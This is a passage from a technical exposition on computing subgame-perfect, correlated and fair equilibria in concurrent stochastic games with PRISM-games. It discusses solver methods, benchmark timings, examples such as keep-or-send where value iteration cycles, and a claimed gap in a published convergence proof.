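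Kwiatkowska and colleagues justify this switch by noting that the settled side is indifferent and that the other side cannot do better than the MDP's optimum. But the settled side might not help the other. If user 1 had energy left for a second transmission, it could interfere with user 2's message without losing anything, and in some equilibria it would. The program excludes this interference because it computes the equilibrium with the largest sum, in which a side with nothing left to gain helps the other.

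### Finding the equilibria of a bimatrix game

In an equilibrium, a side uses only actions that are best responses to the other side's strategy. Let xᵢ be the probability of row i, yⱼ the probability of column j, and u and v the two sides' equilibrium payoffs. For player 1 in the stag hunt, the conditions are

u ≥ 2 and u ≥ 4y_half + 6y_all,
x_out × (u − 2) = 0 and x_in × (u − 4y_half − 6y_all) = 0.

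Here "out" and "in" stand for player 1's two actions. The first line requires that neither action gives player 1 more than u. The second requires that each action either has probability 0 or gives player 1 exactly u. The coalition has similar conditions for v. These conditions, together with the requirement that each side's probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1, describe exactly the equilibria. This is a linear complementarity problem, because in each product at least one of two linear expressions must be 0.

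Because these products multiply unknowns together, they are awkward for a constraint solver. PRISM-games avoids them with the method of labelled polytopes, which gives each action of either side its own label. A side's strategy has the labels of that side's actions that it never uses, and of the other side's actions that are best responses to it. The strategies that share a label form a polytope, a region with flat sides. A profile is an equilibrium if its two strategies together have every label, because every action is then either unused or a best response.

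| Profile in the stag hunt | Labels of player 1's strategy | Labels of the coalition's strategy | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 in, all cooperate | out, all | none, half, in | nothing |
| The mixed equilibrium | none, all | half, out, in | nothing |
| Player 1 out, all cooperate | in, none | none, half, in | out, all |

In the last row, the missing labels are the two actions that the sides use although they have better responses.

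Each label corresponds to a few linear inequalities, and the requirement that every label appears combines them with "and" and "or". An SMT solver is a program that decides whether such a combination of constraints has a solution and, if so, returns one. PRISM-games can use Z3 or Yices as its solver. It has the solver find an equilibrium, adds a constraint that rules out the combination of actions used in it, and repeats until no solution is left. It then compares the sums for the equilibria it found.

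The program rules out whole combinations of actions because a game can have infinitely many equilibria. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give an example in which each player's action affects only the other player's payoff, so every profile is an equilibrium. Player 1 decides whether player 2 gets 2 or 4, and player 2 decides whether player 1 gets 0 or 1. Each player can use the first action, the second or both, which makes nine combinations, and only one of them has the best payoffs, (1, 4).

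The example also shows why the program can't delete every action that is never better than another. Doing so is safe for finding some equilibrium, but here it could remove the action that gives player 2 a payoff of 4, because that action is no better for player 1.

### How hard is a single bimatrix game?

Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding even one equilibrium of a bimatrix game, although one exists for matrix games. Papadimitriou placed the bimatrix problem in the class PPAD, where a solution always exists because it lies at the end of a path through a graph, but the path may be exponentially long.

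PRISM-games has to find the best equilibrium, which is even harder than finding any equilibrium. Gilboa and Zemel proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a bimatrix game has an equilibrium in which each player gets at least a given payoff. Listing all equilibria also takes exponential time in the worst case, because their number can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues timed their method on standard families of test games, with a limit of two hours. These are some of the results for "max" queries with Yices, the faster solver:

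| Type of game | Actions per player | Equilibria found | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | 4 | 51 | 0.05 |
| Dispersion | 8 | 6,051 | 1.8 |
| Dispersion | 12 | 523,251 | 6,368 |
| Majority voting | 16 | 61,441 | 532.5 |
| Covariant | 16 | 103 | 764.8 |
| Random payoffs | 16 | 81 | 2,370 |

In a dispersion game, the players want to choose different actions. If they choose from two sets of actions that don't overlap, they never pick the same action and neither can do better. With 12 actions, there are 523,250 ways to pick two such sets. The one remaining equilibrium is for both players to choose among all 12 actions with equal probability. The solver therefore took nearly two hours to find hundreds of thousands of equilibria with the same, best possible payoffs.

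A "min" query on the same game took only 6 seconds. Players who minimise these numbers want to choose the same action, and they are in equilibrium if both choose uniformly at random from the same set of actions. There are 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 such sets, which is the number of equilibria the solver found.

The solving time depends on more than the number of equilibria. The random game had only 81 equilibria but took more than four times as long as the voting game. With 16 actions each, the players have more than 4.2 billion combinations of actions they might use, and the solver has to rule out an equilibrium in every combination where it hasn't found one.

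These times are for a single bimatrix game, and a model checker may have to solve one for every state in every iteration. The method is practical mainly because players usually have few choices at a time. In the case studies with equilibrium queries, neither side has more than four actions in a state.

### Play without a step limit

For unbounded objectives, the program repeats the calculation until the sum of the two values appears to converge. It uses the sum because the individual values may not be unique. As with guarantees, a small change between iterations doesn't prove that the error is small. The estimates can also fall from one iteration to the next, so an early estimate isn't a safe lower bound.

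The method also requires a kind of stopping game, in which both objectives are decided with probability 1 whatever the players do. For the total reward until φ, play must reach φ with probability 1 under every profile. For the probability of φ₁ U φ₂, play must reach a state where φ₂ holds or φ₁ fails with probability 1. Without these conditions, the values may never converge. Graph algorithms can check both conditions.

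Many of the small games used so far violate this requirement without a step limit. The two channel users can both wait forever, and a sender and a jammer can pick the same channel in every slot. The analyst can add a deadline, as in the two-step query above, or change the model so that waiting must eventually end.

Taken literally, the second condition would require play to reach φ with probability 1 under every profile when the formula is F φ ("eventually φ"), because F φ means "true U φ" and "true" never fails. The answer would then always be 1. To get a useful answer about a message that may be lost, the analyst can label the states where it is lost and write ¬lost U sent. In their earlier paper, Kwiatkowska and colleagues instead prohibited sets of states in which play can stay forever but which it can also leave. That condition allows F sent in a game where the message can be lost for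 good.

If only one objective has a step limit, the program adds a step counter to the state and labels the states in which the limit has not yet passed. This produces a larger game in which both objectives are unbounded, and the program can solve it in the usual way.

The strategies it produces may need randomisation and a little memory. As with guarantees, they depend on the number of steps left if there is a limit. They also need one bit of memory to record whether play has switched to the MDP. For example, suppose a robot has visited its goal and moved on. Its objective is settled, so it should help the other robot. But if the state contains only the robots' positions, it could be the same as before the visit, so the strategy has to record that the visit took place.

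Kwiatkowska and colleagues prove that, for any ε > 0, the strategies form a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium after enough iterations, but give no formula for the number needed. An analyst can instead measure ε afterwards by fixing one side's strategy and solving the resulting MDP, which shows how much the other side could gain by deviating. In all the group's case studies with unbounded objectives, the measured ε was 0.

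## When does the computation miss the best equilibrium, or fail to settle?

PRISM-games builds an equilibrium backwards, choosing an equilibrium with the largest sum of payoffs in each bimatrix game. The result can have a much lower sum than the best equilibrium of the whole game, which may depend on a threat that this rule discards. Without a step limit, the estimates can also cycle forever, even in games that meet the stopping condition from the previous section.

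### A threat that the program discards

Suppose that two players play two one-shot games in a row. The first is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the second game, each player chooses A or B. Both get 3 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. The query is

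⟨⟨1:2⟩⟩max=? ( R[ C≤2 ] + R[ C≤2 ] )

The program starts with the second game, which has three equilibria: both players choose A, both choose B, or both randomise for an expected payoff of 3/4 each. The program selects the one with payoffs (3, 3) and adds 3 to every entry of the first table. Defecting is still better by 1 whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium of the first game is for both to defect. The query returns (4, 4), a sum of 8.

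The players can do better. Suppose both cooperate in the first game, then choose A in the second if both cooperated and B otherwise. Cooperating gives a player 3 + 3 = 6, while defecting gives 4 + 1 = 5. Whatever happened in the first game, neither player can gain by unilaterally changing their choice in the second. The profile is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and its sum of 12 is the highest any profile can achieve.

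Benoit and Krishna showed in *Finitely Repeated Games* (1985) that players who repeat a one-shot game a fixed number of times can sustain payoffs above those of its equilibria if the game has several equilibria with different payoffs. The worse equilibria then serve as punishments.

The loss can grow with the length of the game. If the players play k rounds of the prisoner's dilemma before the coordination game, the program returns a sum of 2k + 6. They could get 6k + 6 by cooperating in every round and, if anyone defects, defecting in all later rounds and playing B in the coordination game.

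Adding the history of the first game to the state doesn't help, because the model then contains four copies of the second game and the program selects (3, 3) in each.

### What "welfare-optimal" means over several steps

Kwiatkowska and colleagues define a welfare-optimal equilibrium for one-shot games, where it has the largest sum of all equilibria. They define subgame perfection separately, for games with several steps. The equilibrium formulas combine the two terms, and the combination has at least three possible meanings:

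| The selected equilibrium has | Sum in the two-stage game |
|---|---|
| the largest sum of all subgame-perfect equilibria | 12 |
| the largest such sum from every point in the game onwards | no such equilibrium |
| the largest sum at each step, given the choices already fixed for later steps | 8 |

No equilibrium satisfies the middle row because the players would have to choose A after every history, and then nothing would deter them from defecting.

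The algorithm follows the last row, but the top row is closer to the one-shot definition, which compares an equilibrium with all others. The correctness proof treats the two as equivalent. Its reasoning is that the profile is welfare-optimal because the program selects a welfare-optimal equilibrium in each bimatrix game, but the two-stage game is a counterexample.

Gerlach, Löding and Ábrahám (2025) also write, in *A Hyperlogic for Strategies in Stochastic Games (Extended Version)*, that rPATL covers "subgame perfect social welfare optimal Nash equilibria". Their own logic for turn-based games, HyperSt², can compare the probabilities that different strategies produce, so an analyst can state explicitly that one strategy is better than all others.

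The difference affects threshold queries. With a fixed number of steps, the program's profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so its sum is a lower bound on the best equilibrium's sum. If the program reports that a "max" formula with the threshold ≥8 is true, an equilibrium with a sum of at least 8 exists. But it would report that the formula with ≥10 is false, although there is an equilibrium with a sum of 12. If it reports that a formula with an upper threshold is true, that threshold is guaranteed to hold for every subgame-perfect equilibrium only if the program has found the true maximum.

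One argument for the lower number is that players might renegotiate. After a defection, both would prefer (3, 3) to the punishment (1, 1), so they might agree to skip the punishment. If they expect to do that, the threat of punishment won't deter them from defecting. Game theorists call an equilibrium that survives this kind of renegotiation renegotiation-proof. In the two-stage game, the program's answer is what players would get if they could always renegotiate.

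### A punishment that costs nothing

That argument doesn't cover every case. Suppose two users each want to get a message through within two steps. In the first step, user 2 can leave the channel free or take it. If user 2 leaves it free, user 1's message gets through. If user 2 takes it, user 1's message is lost for good and user 2's gets through with probability 0.5. In the second step, if user 2 hasn't succeeded, user 1 decides whether to relay user 2's message, which would then arrive with probability 0.8.

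User 1's objective is settled by the second step, so the program assumes that user 1 will then help user 2, as described in the previous section. With that help, user 2 succeeds with probability 0.8 after leaving the channel free and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 after taking it. User 2 therefore takes the channel, and the program returns (0, 0.9).

But user 1 could adopt the strategy of relaying the message only if user 2 leaves the channel free. Taking the channel would then give user 2 a probability of only 0.5, so user 2 would leave it free and the result would be (1, 0.8). The sum is 1.8, twice what the program returns. This is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because user 1 loses nothing by refusing to help after user 2 takes the channel. User 1 would also gain nothing by renegotiating at that point.

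With a fixed number of steps, an analyst can rule out a missed equilibrium if every bimatrix game in the calculation has only one pair of equilibrium payoffs, because the players then have no worse equilibrium to threaten each other with. The solver already lists all the equilibria of each game, so the program could check this as it runs. It would also have to examine the states where one side's objective is settled, because the program solves an MDP in those states and doesn't look for other equilibria.

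### Estimates that swap back and forth

Cycling is a separate problem. Kwiatkowska and colleagues illustrate it with a game that violates their stopping condition. In state s, player 1 can stop the game or pass, which leads to state t. In state t, player 2 can stop the game or pass, which leads back to s, so the players can pass forever. The player who stops wins with probability 1/4 and the other wins with probability 3/4, so each wants the other to stop.

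In this game, the estimates for each state alternate between (1/4, 3/4) and (3/4, 1/4), both of which sum to 1. Because the program tests only the sum for convergence, it could stop and return whichever pair it had reached.

The stopping condition excludes this game, but a small change satisfies the condition without curing the problem. Suppose that each pass ends the game without a winner with probability 1/4. Play now ends with probability 1 whatever the players do. The estimates are:

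| Iteration | State s | State t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5625, 0.1875 | 0.1875, 0.5625 |
| 3 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5625, 0.1875 | 0.1875, 0.5625 |

After the first iteration, each player expects the other to stop, so passing is worth 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, more than stopping is worth. After the second, each expects the other to pass, so passing is worth only 0.75 × 0.1875, or about 0.14, and both go back to stopping. The sum alternates between 1 and 0.75, and the program never terminates.

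The game has simple equilibria, in which one player always stops and the other always passes. The program misses them because it updates both states at once, so both players change their choice together.

### The keep-or-send game

In other games, no equilibrium of this simple kind exists. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (2005), give an example with two players and two states. Player 1 chooses in state 1 and player 2 in state 2:

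| State | Action | Reward to player 1 | Reward to player 2 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keep | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | send | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | keep | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | send | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the original, rewards lose a quarter of their weight with each step. The expected totals are the same if rewards keep their full weight but the game ends with probability 1/4 after each step. This version meets the stopping condition, because play reaches the end with probability 1 under every profile. The query is

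⟨⟨1:2⟩⟩max=? ( R[ F end ] + R[ F end ] )

If each player always makes the same choice, at least one of them can gain by switching. When player 2 always keeps, player 1 gets 9 by sending and 4 by keeping. When player 1 always sends, player 2 gets about 5.14 by sending and 4 by keeping. When player 2 always sends, player 1 gets 4 by keeping and 0 by sending. When player 1 always keeps, player 2 gets 4 by keeping and 0 by sending.

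Zinkevich and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one stationary equilibrium, in which player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12. In *Multiagent Learning in Games*, Greenwald, Gondek and colleagues (2005) list its values as (4, 16/3) in state 1 and (16/3, 4) in state 2, so the sum is about 9.33 in both states.

Value iteration from zero gives:

| Iteration | Player 1 | Player 2 | Values in state 1 | Values in state 2 |
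|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keeps | keeps | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| 2 | sends | keeps | 2.25, 3.75 | 5.25, 1.75 |
| 3 | sends | sends | 3.94, 4.31 | 1.69, 2.81 |
| 4 | keeps | sends | 3.95, 3.23 | 2.95, 3.23 |
| 5 | keeps | keeps | 3.96, 2.43 | 5.21, 3.43 |
| 6 | keeps | keeps | 3.97, 1.82 | 6.91, 3.57 |
| 7 | sends | keeps | 5.18, 5.68 | 8.18, 3.68 |
| 8 | sends | sends | 6.14, 5.76 | 3.89, 4.26 |

In iteration 2, for example, keeping is worth 1 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.75 to player 1 and sending is worth 0.75 × 3 = 2.25, so player 1 sends. The table has no ties, so the rule for choosing among equilibria makes no difference.

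From iteration 2 on, the choices repeat every five iterations forever. Each choice depends only on the difference between that player's values in the two states. When player 1 sends and player 2 keeps, both states lead to state 2, so the later rewards cancel out of these differences. Player 1's value is then 3 higher in state 2, and player 2's is 2 higher in state 1, whatever the earlier estimates were. These two differences determine the next five pairs of choices, and in the fifth, player 1 again sends and player 2 keeps, which restarts the cycle.

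The sum in state 1 approaches a cycle of about 12.4, 13.0, 10.8, 9.1 and 7.8, so a program that stops only when the sum settles will never stop.

The computation also cycles if it starts from the equilibrium values, where each player is indifferent between keeping and sending. The program breaks the tie by choosing the larger sum, so player 1 sends and player 2 keeps, and the cycle begins. Zinkevich and colleagues prove more generally that the bimatrix games don't contain enough information to recover the equilibrium. Another game has the same payoff tables at its own unique stationary equilibrium, but its players use different probabilities.

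### Where the convergence proof fails

Kwiatkowska and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that the values converge under the stopping condition. Their proof treats the game cut off after n steps as a one-shot game in which each action is a complete strategy. They are right that the payoffs of these one-shot games converge uniformly as n grows, meaning that for large n the payoffs of every profile are close to their limits. In keep-or-send, the rewards after step n add at most 12 × 0.75ⁿ to a player's expected total.

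The proof then wrongly concludes that the equilibrium values converge too. A tiny change in payoffs can make a player prefer a different action, and that action can be much better or worse for the other player. Suppose only player 1 has a choice. Action a always pays (1, 0). Action b pays (1 + 1/n, 5) when n is even and (1 − 1/n, 5) when n is odd. The payoffs converge, but the equilibrium sum alternates between about 6 and 1.

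This can't happen in a zero-sum game, because changing each entry of a matrix game by at most ε changes its value by at most ε. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) explains that Shapley's iteration has no counterpart for games that aren't zero-sum because their value is not unique.

The published argument compares Proposition 1 to a theorem that Fudenberg and Levine proved in 1983 for discounted games. Their theorem shows that equilibria of the endless game are limits of near-equilibria of finite games, but it doesn't imply that one selected equilibrium converges as the finite games get longer. In keep-or-send, which is a discounted game, the selected equilibrium doesn't converge.

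The failure also contradicts the theorem from the previous section that the program's strategies form a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium after enough iterations. For unbounded play, the program keeps only the choices from the last iteration. In keep-or-send, these choices are always deterministic and depend only on the state, and no profile of such strategies is an equilibrium.

The values still stay bounded, so some subsequence of the iterations converges. In keep-or-send, taking every fifth iteration gives one. Greenwald and colleagues report that this kind of value iteration converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games and in games where the players have identical interests. It also converges if play can never return to an earlier state, as in a model with a draining battery or a countdown to a deadline, because the calculation then finishes after finitely many iterations.

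### How often do games cycle?

Zinkevich and colleagues tested value iteration on random games with the same discount of 3/4. They drew each reward from the whole numbers from 0 to 99 and gave each joint action a single, randomly chosen next state. Most of the turn-based games converged to a stationary equilibrium. Of those that didn't, 48% had no deterministic stationary equilibrium, as in keep-or-send. The rest had one that value iteration failed to find.

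Convergence failed more often with simultaneous moves and with more states. In 26% of the games with ten states and three actions per player, none of the eight methods tested converged to a stationary equilibrium. These methods mostly used correlated equilibria, in which a referee may coordinate the players' choices, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often PRISM-games would fail to converge.

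In the same experiments, almost all the games that failed to converge settled into a repeating pattern. Zinkevich and colleagues interpret this pattern as a cyclic equilibrium, which suggests a way to use it. The players follow a shared clock and go through the pattern's choices in reverse order, because the iteration number is the number of steps that remain.

In keep-or-send, player 1 can start by sending. Player 2 then keeps three times and sends the game back to state 1, and the pattern repeats. This gives about 6.8 to player 1 and 6.2 to player 2. Neither player can gain by deviating at any point, so this pattern is an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium. The payoffs sum to 13.0, compared with 9.3 for the stationary equilibrium.

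A threat can improve on the cycle. Suppose player 1 sends and player 2 then keeps for the rest of the game. If player 2 ever sends, both players switch to the cycle at the point where player 1 keeps three times before sending again. Sending is then worth about 2 to player 2, while keeping is worth 4. Starting from state 1, the players get (9, 6), and this sum of 15 is the largest any profile can achieve. Value iteration's estimates for this state never come near that sum.

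Learning methods can find the stationary equilibrium instead. In the experiments of *Combining No-regret and Q-learning* (2019), only two of the learning rules tested on keep-or-send reached the correct probability of 2/3.

### Measuring the gain from deviating

Since the values may not settle, the analyst should check the strategies themselves by measuring ε as described in the previous section. In symbols,

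ε = max over players i and states s of ( bestᵢ(s) − valueᵢ(s) ),

where valueᵢ(s) is what player i gets from state s under the profile, and bestᵢ(s) is the most that player i can get while the other player's strategy stays fixed. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) distinguishes this measure, which covers every state, from one that covers only the start of the game. Subgame perfection requires the stricter one.

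These are the results for the four profiles that the program could store in keep-or-send:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Largest gain | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| sends | keeps | 1.14 | player 2 |
| sends | sends | 4 | player 1 |
| keeps | sends | 4 | player 2 |
| keeps | keeps | 5 | player 1 |

The check therefore detects the failure whichever iteration the program is interrupted at. In the first row, the gain is 1.14 from state 2 but 0.86 from state 1, so checking only the starting state could understate the problem.

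Zinkevich and colleagues show that in a discounted game, if none of the players' values changes by more than d between iterations, no player can gain more than dγ/(1 − γ) by deviating, where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 3/4, this bound is 3d. Each player's values have to be checked separately, because their sum can stay constant while the individual values oscillate.

An analyst could also impose a deadline, since backward induction then always finishes. But the answer may depend heavily on the deadline. With deadlines of 38, 39 and 40 steps, the program would return sums of about 13.0, 10.8 and 9.1 for state 1 of keep-or-send, although only about 1 in 100,000 plays lasts longer than 40 steps.

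The ε of 0 in the case studies of Kwiatkowska and colleagues therefore means that cycling had not stopped the stored profiles from being equilibria, but it does not show that they were the best ones. In the two-stage game at the start of this section, the profile with a sum of 8 also has ε = 0, though it is not the best equilibrium.

### Does an equilibrium exist, and can a program find the best one?

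Under the stopping condition, an exact equilibrium always exists, but finding one is difficult. Fink proved in 1964 that every finite discounted game has a stationary equilibrium, possibly with randomisation. His argument also works for stopping games because their expected results change continuously with the players' strategies. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) combines the cycling result with a proof that even a weaker kind of stationary equilibrium is hard to compute. It concludes that the dynamic programming used for a single decision-maker has no general counterpart for players with different interests.

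Without the stopping condition, even near-equilibria may require memory. Thuijsman, Vrieze and Flesch (1997) describe a three-player stochastic game in which all equilibria are cyclic and, for small ε, no stationary ε-equilibrium exists. But if every player only wants to reach a target, a memoryless ε-equilibrium exists for every ε > 0, however many players there are, as Chatterjee, Majumdar and Jurdziński proved in *On Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (2004). They also showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether such a game has a memoryless ε-equilibrium that gives each player at least a specified probability of success.

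Some questions about exact equilibria with unlimited memory have no general algorithm. Ummels and Wojtczak proved that it is undecidable whether a turn-based stochastic game has a Nash equilibrium in which a particular player wins with probability 1. Their proof needs many players. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (Bouyer, Markey and Stan, 2014) needs only three, in games where the only randomness comes from the players' own strategies. It also proves that it is undecidable whether such a game has an equilibrium whose sum of payoffs meets a given bound. These results concern ordinary Nash equilibria among three or more players, so they don't rule out an algorithm for the two-sided, subgame-perfect queries of rPATL.

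Limiting the players' memory can make such questions decidable. Gerlach and colleagues prove that checking HyperSt² formulas is undecidable in general but decidable for strategies with bounded memory. For deterministic strategies without memory, checking takes at most exponential time. In keep-or-send, however, a search restricted to those strategies would find no equilibrium. Deterministic strategies with a five-step clock as memory are enough for the cyclic equilibrium with a sum of 13.0.

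## What changes with three or more sides, shared signals or a fairness criterion?

The equilibrium queries so far divide the players into two sides, and each side acts as a single player. This hides any conflict of interest within a side. In 2020, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, in *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games*, extended rPATL to any number of sides. One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma with three players:

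| Number of players who defect | Payoff to each cooperator | Payoff to each defector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | – |
| 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | – | 1 |

Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other two do, so the only equilibrium is for all three to defect, where each gets 1.

The two-sided query ⟨⟨1:2,3⟩⟩max=? gives a very different answer because players 2 and 3 maximise their joint payoff. If player 1 defects, they get 6 together by cooperating, 5 if one of them defects and 2 if both do. Cooperating is also best for them if player 1 cooperates, so the query returns 9 for player 1 and 6 for the pair. But player 2 gets only 3 of that 6 and could get 5 by defecting alone, so this is an equilibrium only if players 2 and 3 are bound to act together.

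The three-sided query removes that assumption:

⟨⟨1:2:3⟩⟩max=? ( R[ C≤1 ] + R[ C≤1 ] + R[ C≤1 ] )

It returns 1 for each player, and the sum falls from 15 to 3. In general, a formula with m coalitions has the form ⟨⟨C₁:…:Cₘ⟩⟩, followed by one objective for each coalition. The rule for choosing among equilibria stays the same.

### Searching one support at a time

With more than two sides, PRISM-games uses a different method to solve the one-shot game in each state. A support specifies which actions each player uses with positive probability. A player with k actions has 2ᵏ − 1 possible sets of actions, so three players have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 supports with two actions each and 29,791 with five actions each.

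Every action in the support must again be a best response. With two players, this gives linear conditions for each support, because player 1's payoff from an action is linear in player 2's probabilities. With three players, the conditions are generally nonlinear because each payoff depends on products of the other two players' probabilities.

Suppose several users each choose to transmit or wait. A user who transmits alone gets 1, users who transmit at the same time get 0, and a user who waits gets 1/2 from a slower channel. If two users each transmit with probability p, each is indifferent between transmitting and waiting when 1 − p = 1/2, so p = 1/2. With three users, the condition is (1 − p)² = 1/2, so p = 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29. This equilibrium probability is irrational even though the payoffs are rational, so no linear program with these payoffs could have it as its only solution.

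The program first removes actions that are always worse than another. It then gives each support to the constraint solver Z3 for at most 20 milliseconds. If Z3 proves that the conditions have no solution, the program discards the support. In the prisoner's dilemma, any support in which someone cooperates fails, because defecting always gives a payoff at least 1 higher. The program passes the remaining supports to Ipopt, a nonlinear optimiser, which looks for the equilibrium with the largest sum of payoffs.

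Kwiatkowska and colleagues tested this on randomly generated games. In the covariant games, the players' random payoffs are correlated:

| Type of game | Players | Actions each | Supports | Ruled out by Z3 | Ipopt time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 3 | 3 | 343 | 330 | 0.3 |
| Majority voting | 3 | 5 | 29,791 | 26,250 | 337 |
| Covariant | 3 | 3 | 343 | 304 | 7.6 |
| Covariant | 3 | 5 | 29,791 | 14,271 | 5,801 |
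| Covariant | 5 | 3 | 16,807 | 6,600 | 5,002 |

In the larger covariant games, Z3 ran out of time on more than half of the supports. Z3's rejections are proofs, but Ipopt searches for a local optimum, and the nonlinear problem can have several, so the program may miss the best equilibrium even in a one-shot game.

A third side also complicates what happens once one side's objective is settled. With two sides, the program can then solve an MDP in which both sides work towards the remaining objective. With three, the settled side can still affect the other two, and merging it with one of them would give that one an unfair advantage over the other. The program therefore keeps the settled side in the game with a fixed payoff, and computes separate values for each combination of sides that have succeeded or failed.

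### Private recommendations

Players randomise independently in a Nash equilibrium, but a mediator can coordinate them in a correlated equilibrium. The mediator draws a joint action from a known probability distribution and privately tells each player only their own recommended action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying, given what their recommendation reveals about the others' actions and assuming that the others obey. Robert Aumann introduced the concept in 1974.

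Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, illustrates it with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other:

| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Player 1 dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one player dares and the other swerves. In the third, each player swerves with probability 2/3 and gets 4⅔ on average.

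Suppose a mediator chooses each of the three cells without a crash with probability 1/3. A player told to dare knows the other will swerve, and obeys. A player told to swerve knows the other is equally likely to swerve or dare. Swerving is then worth 1/2 × 6 + 1/2 × 2 = 4 and daring is worth 1/2 × 7 = 3.5, so this player obeys too. Each player gets 5 on average, which is more than in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

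The general condition for player 1 is that, for every recommended action a and every alternative a′,

sum over b of ( p(a, b) × ( u₁(a, b) − u₁(a′, b) ) ) ≥ 0,

where p(a, b) is the probability that the mediator chooses the joint action (a, b) and u₁ is player 1's payoff. Player 2 has the same kind of constraint. In chicken, let s be the probability that both swerve, d₁ and d₂ the probabilities that only player 1 or only player 2 dares, and c the probability of a crash. The constraints are

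2d₂ ≥ s and d₁ ≥ 2c for player 1,
2d₁ ≥ s and d₂ ≥ 2c for player 2.

The sum of the payoffs, 12s + 9d₁ + 9d₂, is largest at s = 1/2 and d₁ = d₂ = 1/4, where each player gets 5.25. The mediator can't recommend that both swerve more than half the time, because a player told to swerve would then think the other so likely to swerve that they would prefer to dare.

The gain can be much larger. *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which three cars meet at an intersection and car 2's path crosses the paths of the other two. A car that proceeds safely gets 5, and a car that yields gets −5, or −10 if all three yield. A car in an accident loses 100 or 1,000, depending on who had the right of way. In the best Nash equilibrium, car 2 yields and the other two proceed, with payoffs (5, −5, 5).

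In a variant with a reckless driver, car 2 loses only 4.5 if all three cars collide. If the others are certain to proceed, car 2 now prefers the collision to yielding. The best Nash equilibrium is now for car 2 to proceed and the others to yield, and the sum drops from 5 to −5.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues write that the best correlated equilibrium is still for car 2 to yield and the others to proceed. This can't be exactly right, because a recommendation that never varies is a correlated equilibrium only if it is also a Nash equilibrium. But a mediator can come very close. About once in 2,000 times, it tells car 1 to yield as well, so car 2 risks colliding with car 3 alone if it proceeds anyway, with a penalty of 1,000. About once in 200,000 times, the mediator tells car 2 to proceed and the others to yield, which is enough to make car 1 obey when told to yield. The sum is then above 4.99.

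### Why correlated equilibria are cheaper to compute

The unknowns in a correlated equilibrium are the probabilities of joint actions, so the constraints contain no products of unknowns, however many players there are. Solving one linear program therefore finds the correlated equilibrium with the largest sum of payoffs, without listing all equilibria or going through supports. For eight players with three actions each, the linear program has 6,561 variables and 48 obedience constraints, while the search for Nash equilibria has to consider 5,764,801 supports.

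The number of variables still grows exponentially with the number of players. For example, twenty players with two actions each have more than a million joint actions. But the payoff table that describes the game already has an entry for every player at each joint action, so it has at least as many entries as the linear program has variables.

Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so in a one-shot game the best correlated equilibrium has at least as large a sum as the best Nash equilibrium. Over several steps, however, the program can return a smaller sum with correlated equilibria. Suppose player 1 can end play before a game of chicken, with payoffs of 5 for player 1 and 20 for player 2. With Nash equilibria, the program computes a value of 4⅔ for each player in chicken, so player 1 ends play and the sum is 25. With correlated equilibria, it computes 5.25 for each, so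 player 1 plays on and the sum is 10.5. The equilibrium with a sum of 25 is still a correlated equilibrium of the whole game, but the program discards it by choosing the largest sum at the last step.

Value iteration can still cycle, too. In the keep-or-send game from the previous section, only one player has a choice in each state, so a mediator has nothing to coordinate and value iteration cycles as before. Kwiatkowska and colleagues write that changing the type of equilibrium doesn't change the correctness proof, so the proof still has the same gap.

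### What a real system must supply

To use a correlated equilibrium, a system needs a mediator that draws random recommendations throughout the game, since the right distribution can differ from state to state. The players must know the distributions and be unable to influence the draws. The mediator doesn't need the power to enforce its recommendations.

In some games, the recommendations must also be private. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe the signals as public, but their formal definition gives each player a separate one. In chicken, if both players could see that the mediator had told both to swerve, each would dare. With a signal that everyone can read, the players can only choose at random among Nash equilibria, which limits the sum of the payoffs in chicken to 9⅓ instead of 10.5. In the channel game, a public signal is enough, because if a lottery picks one of the three users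 to transmit, nobody wants to deviate even after seeing who was picked.

In Aumann's interpretation, a correlated equilibrium needs no mediator. He proved that the players' choices form a correlated equilibrium if they start from the same probabilities about the world, including one another's behaviour, and it is common knowledge that each maximises their expected payoff given their information. The result doesn't determine which correlated equilibrium they will play, so it gives no reason to expect the one a model checker selects.

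### Choosing the fairest equilibrium

The equilibrium with the largest sum may favour some players heavily. Kwiatkowska and colleagues therefore introduce a second criterion, social fairness, which selects an equilibrium with the smallest difference between the highest and the lowest payoff. The user can combine either type of equilibrium with either criterion. For example,

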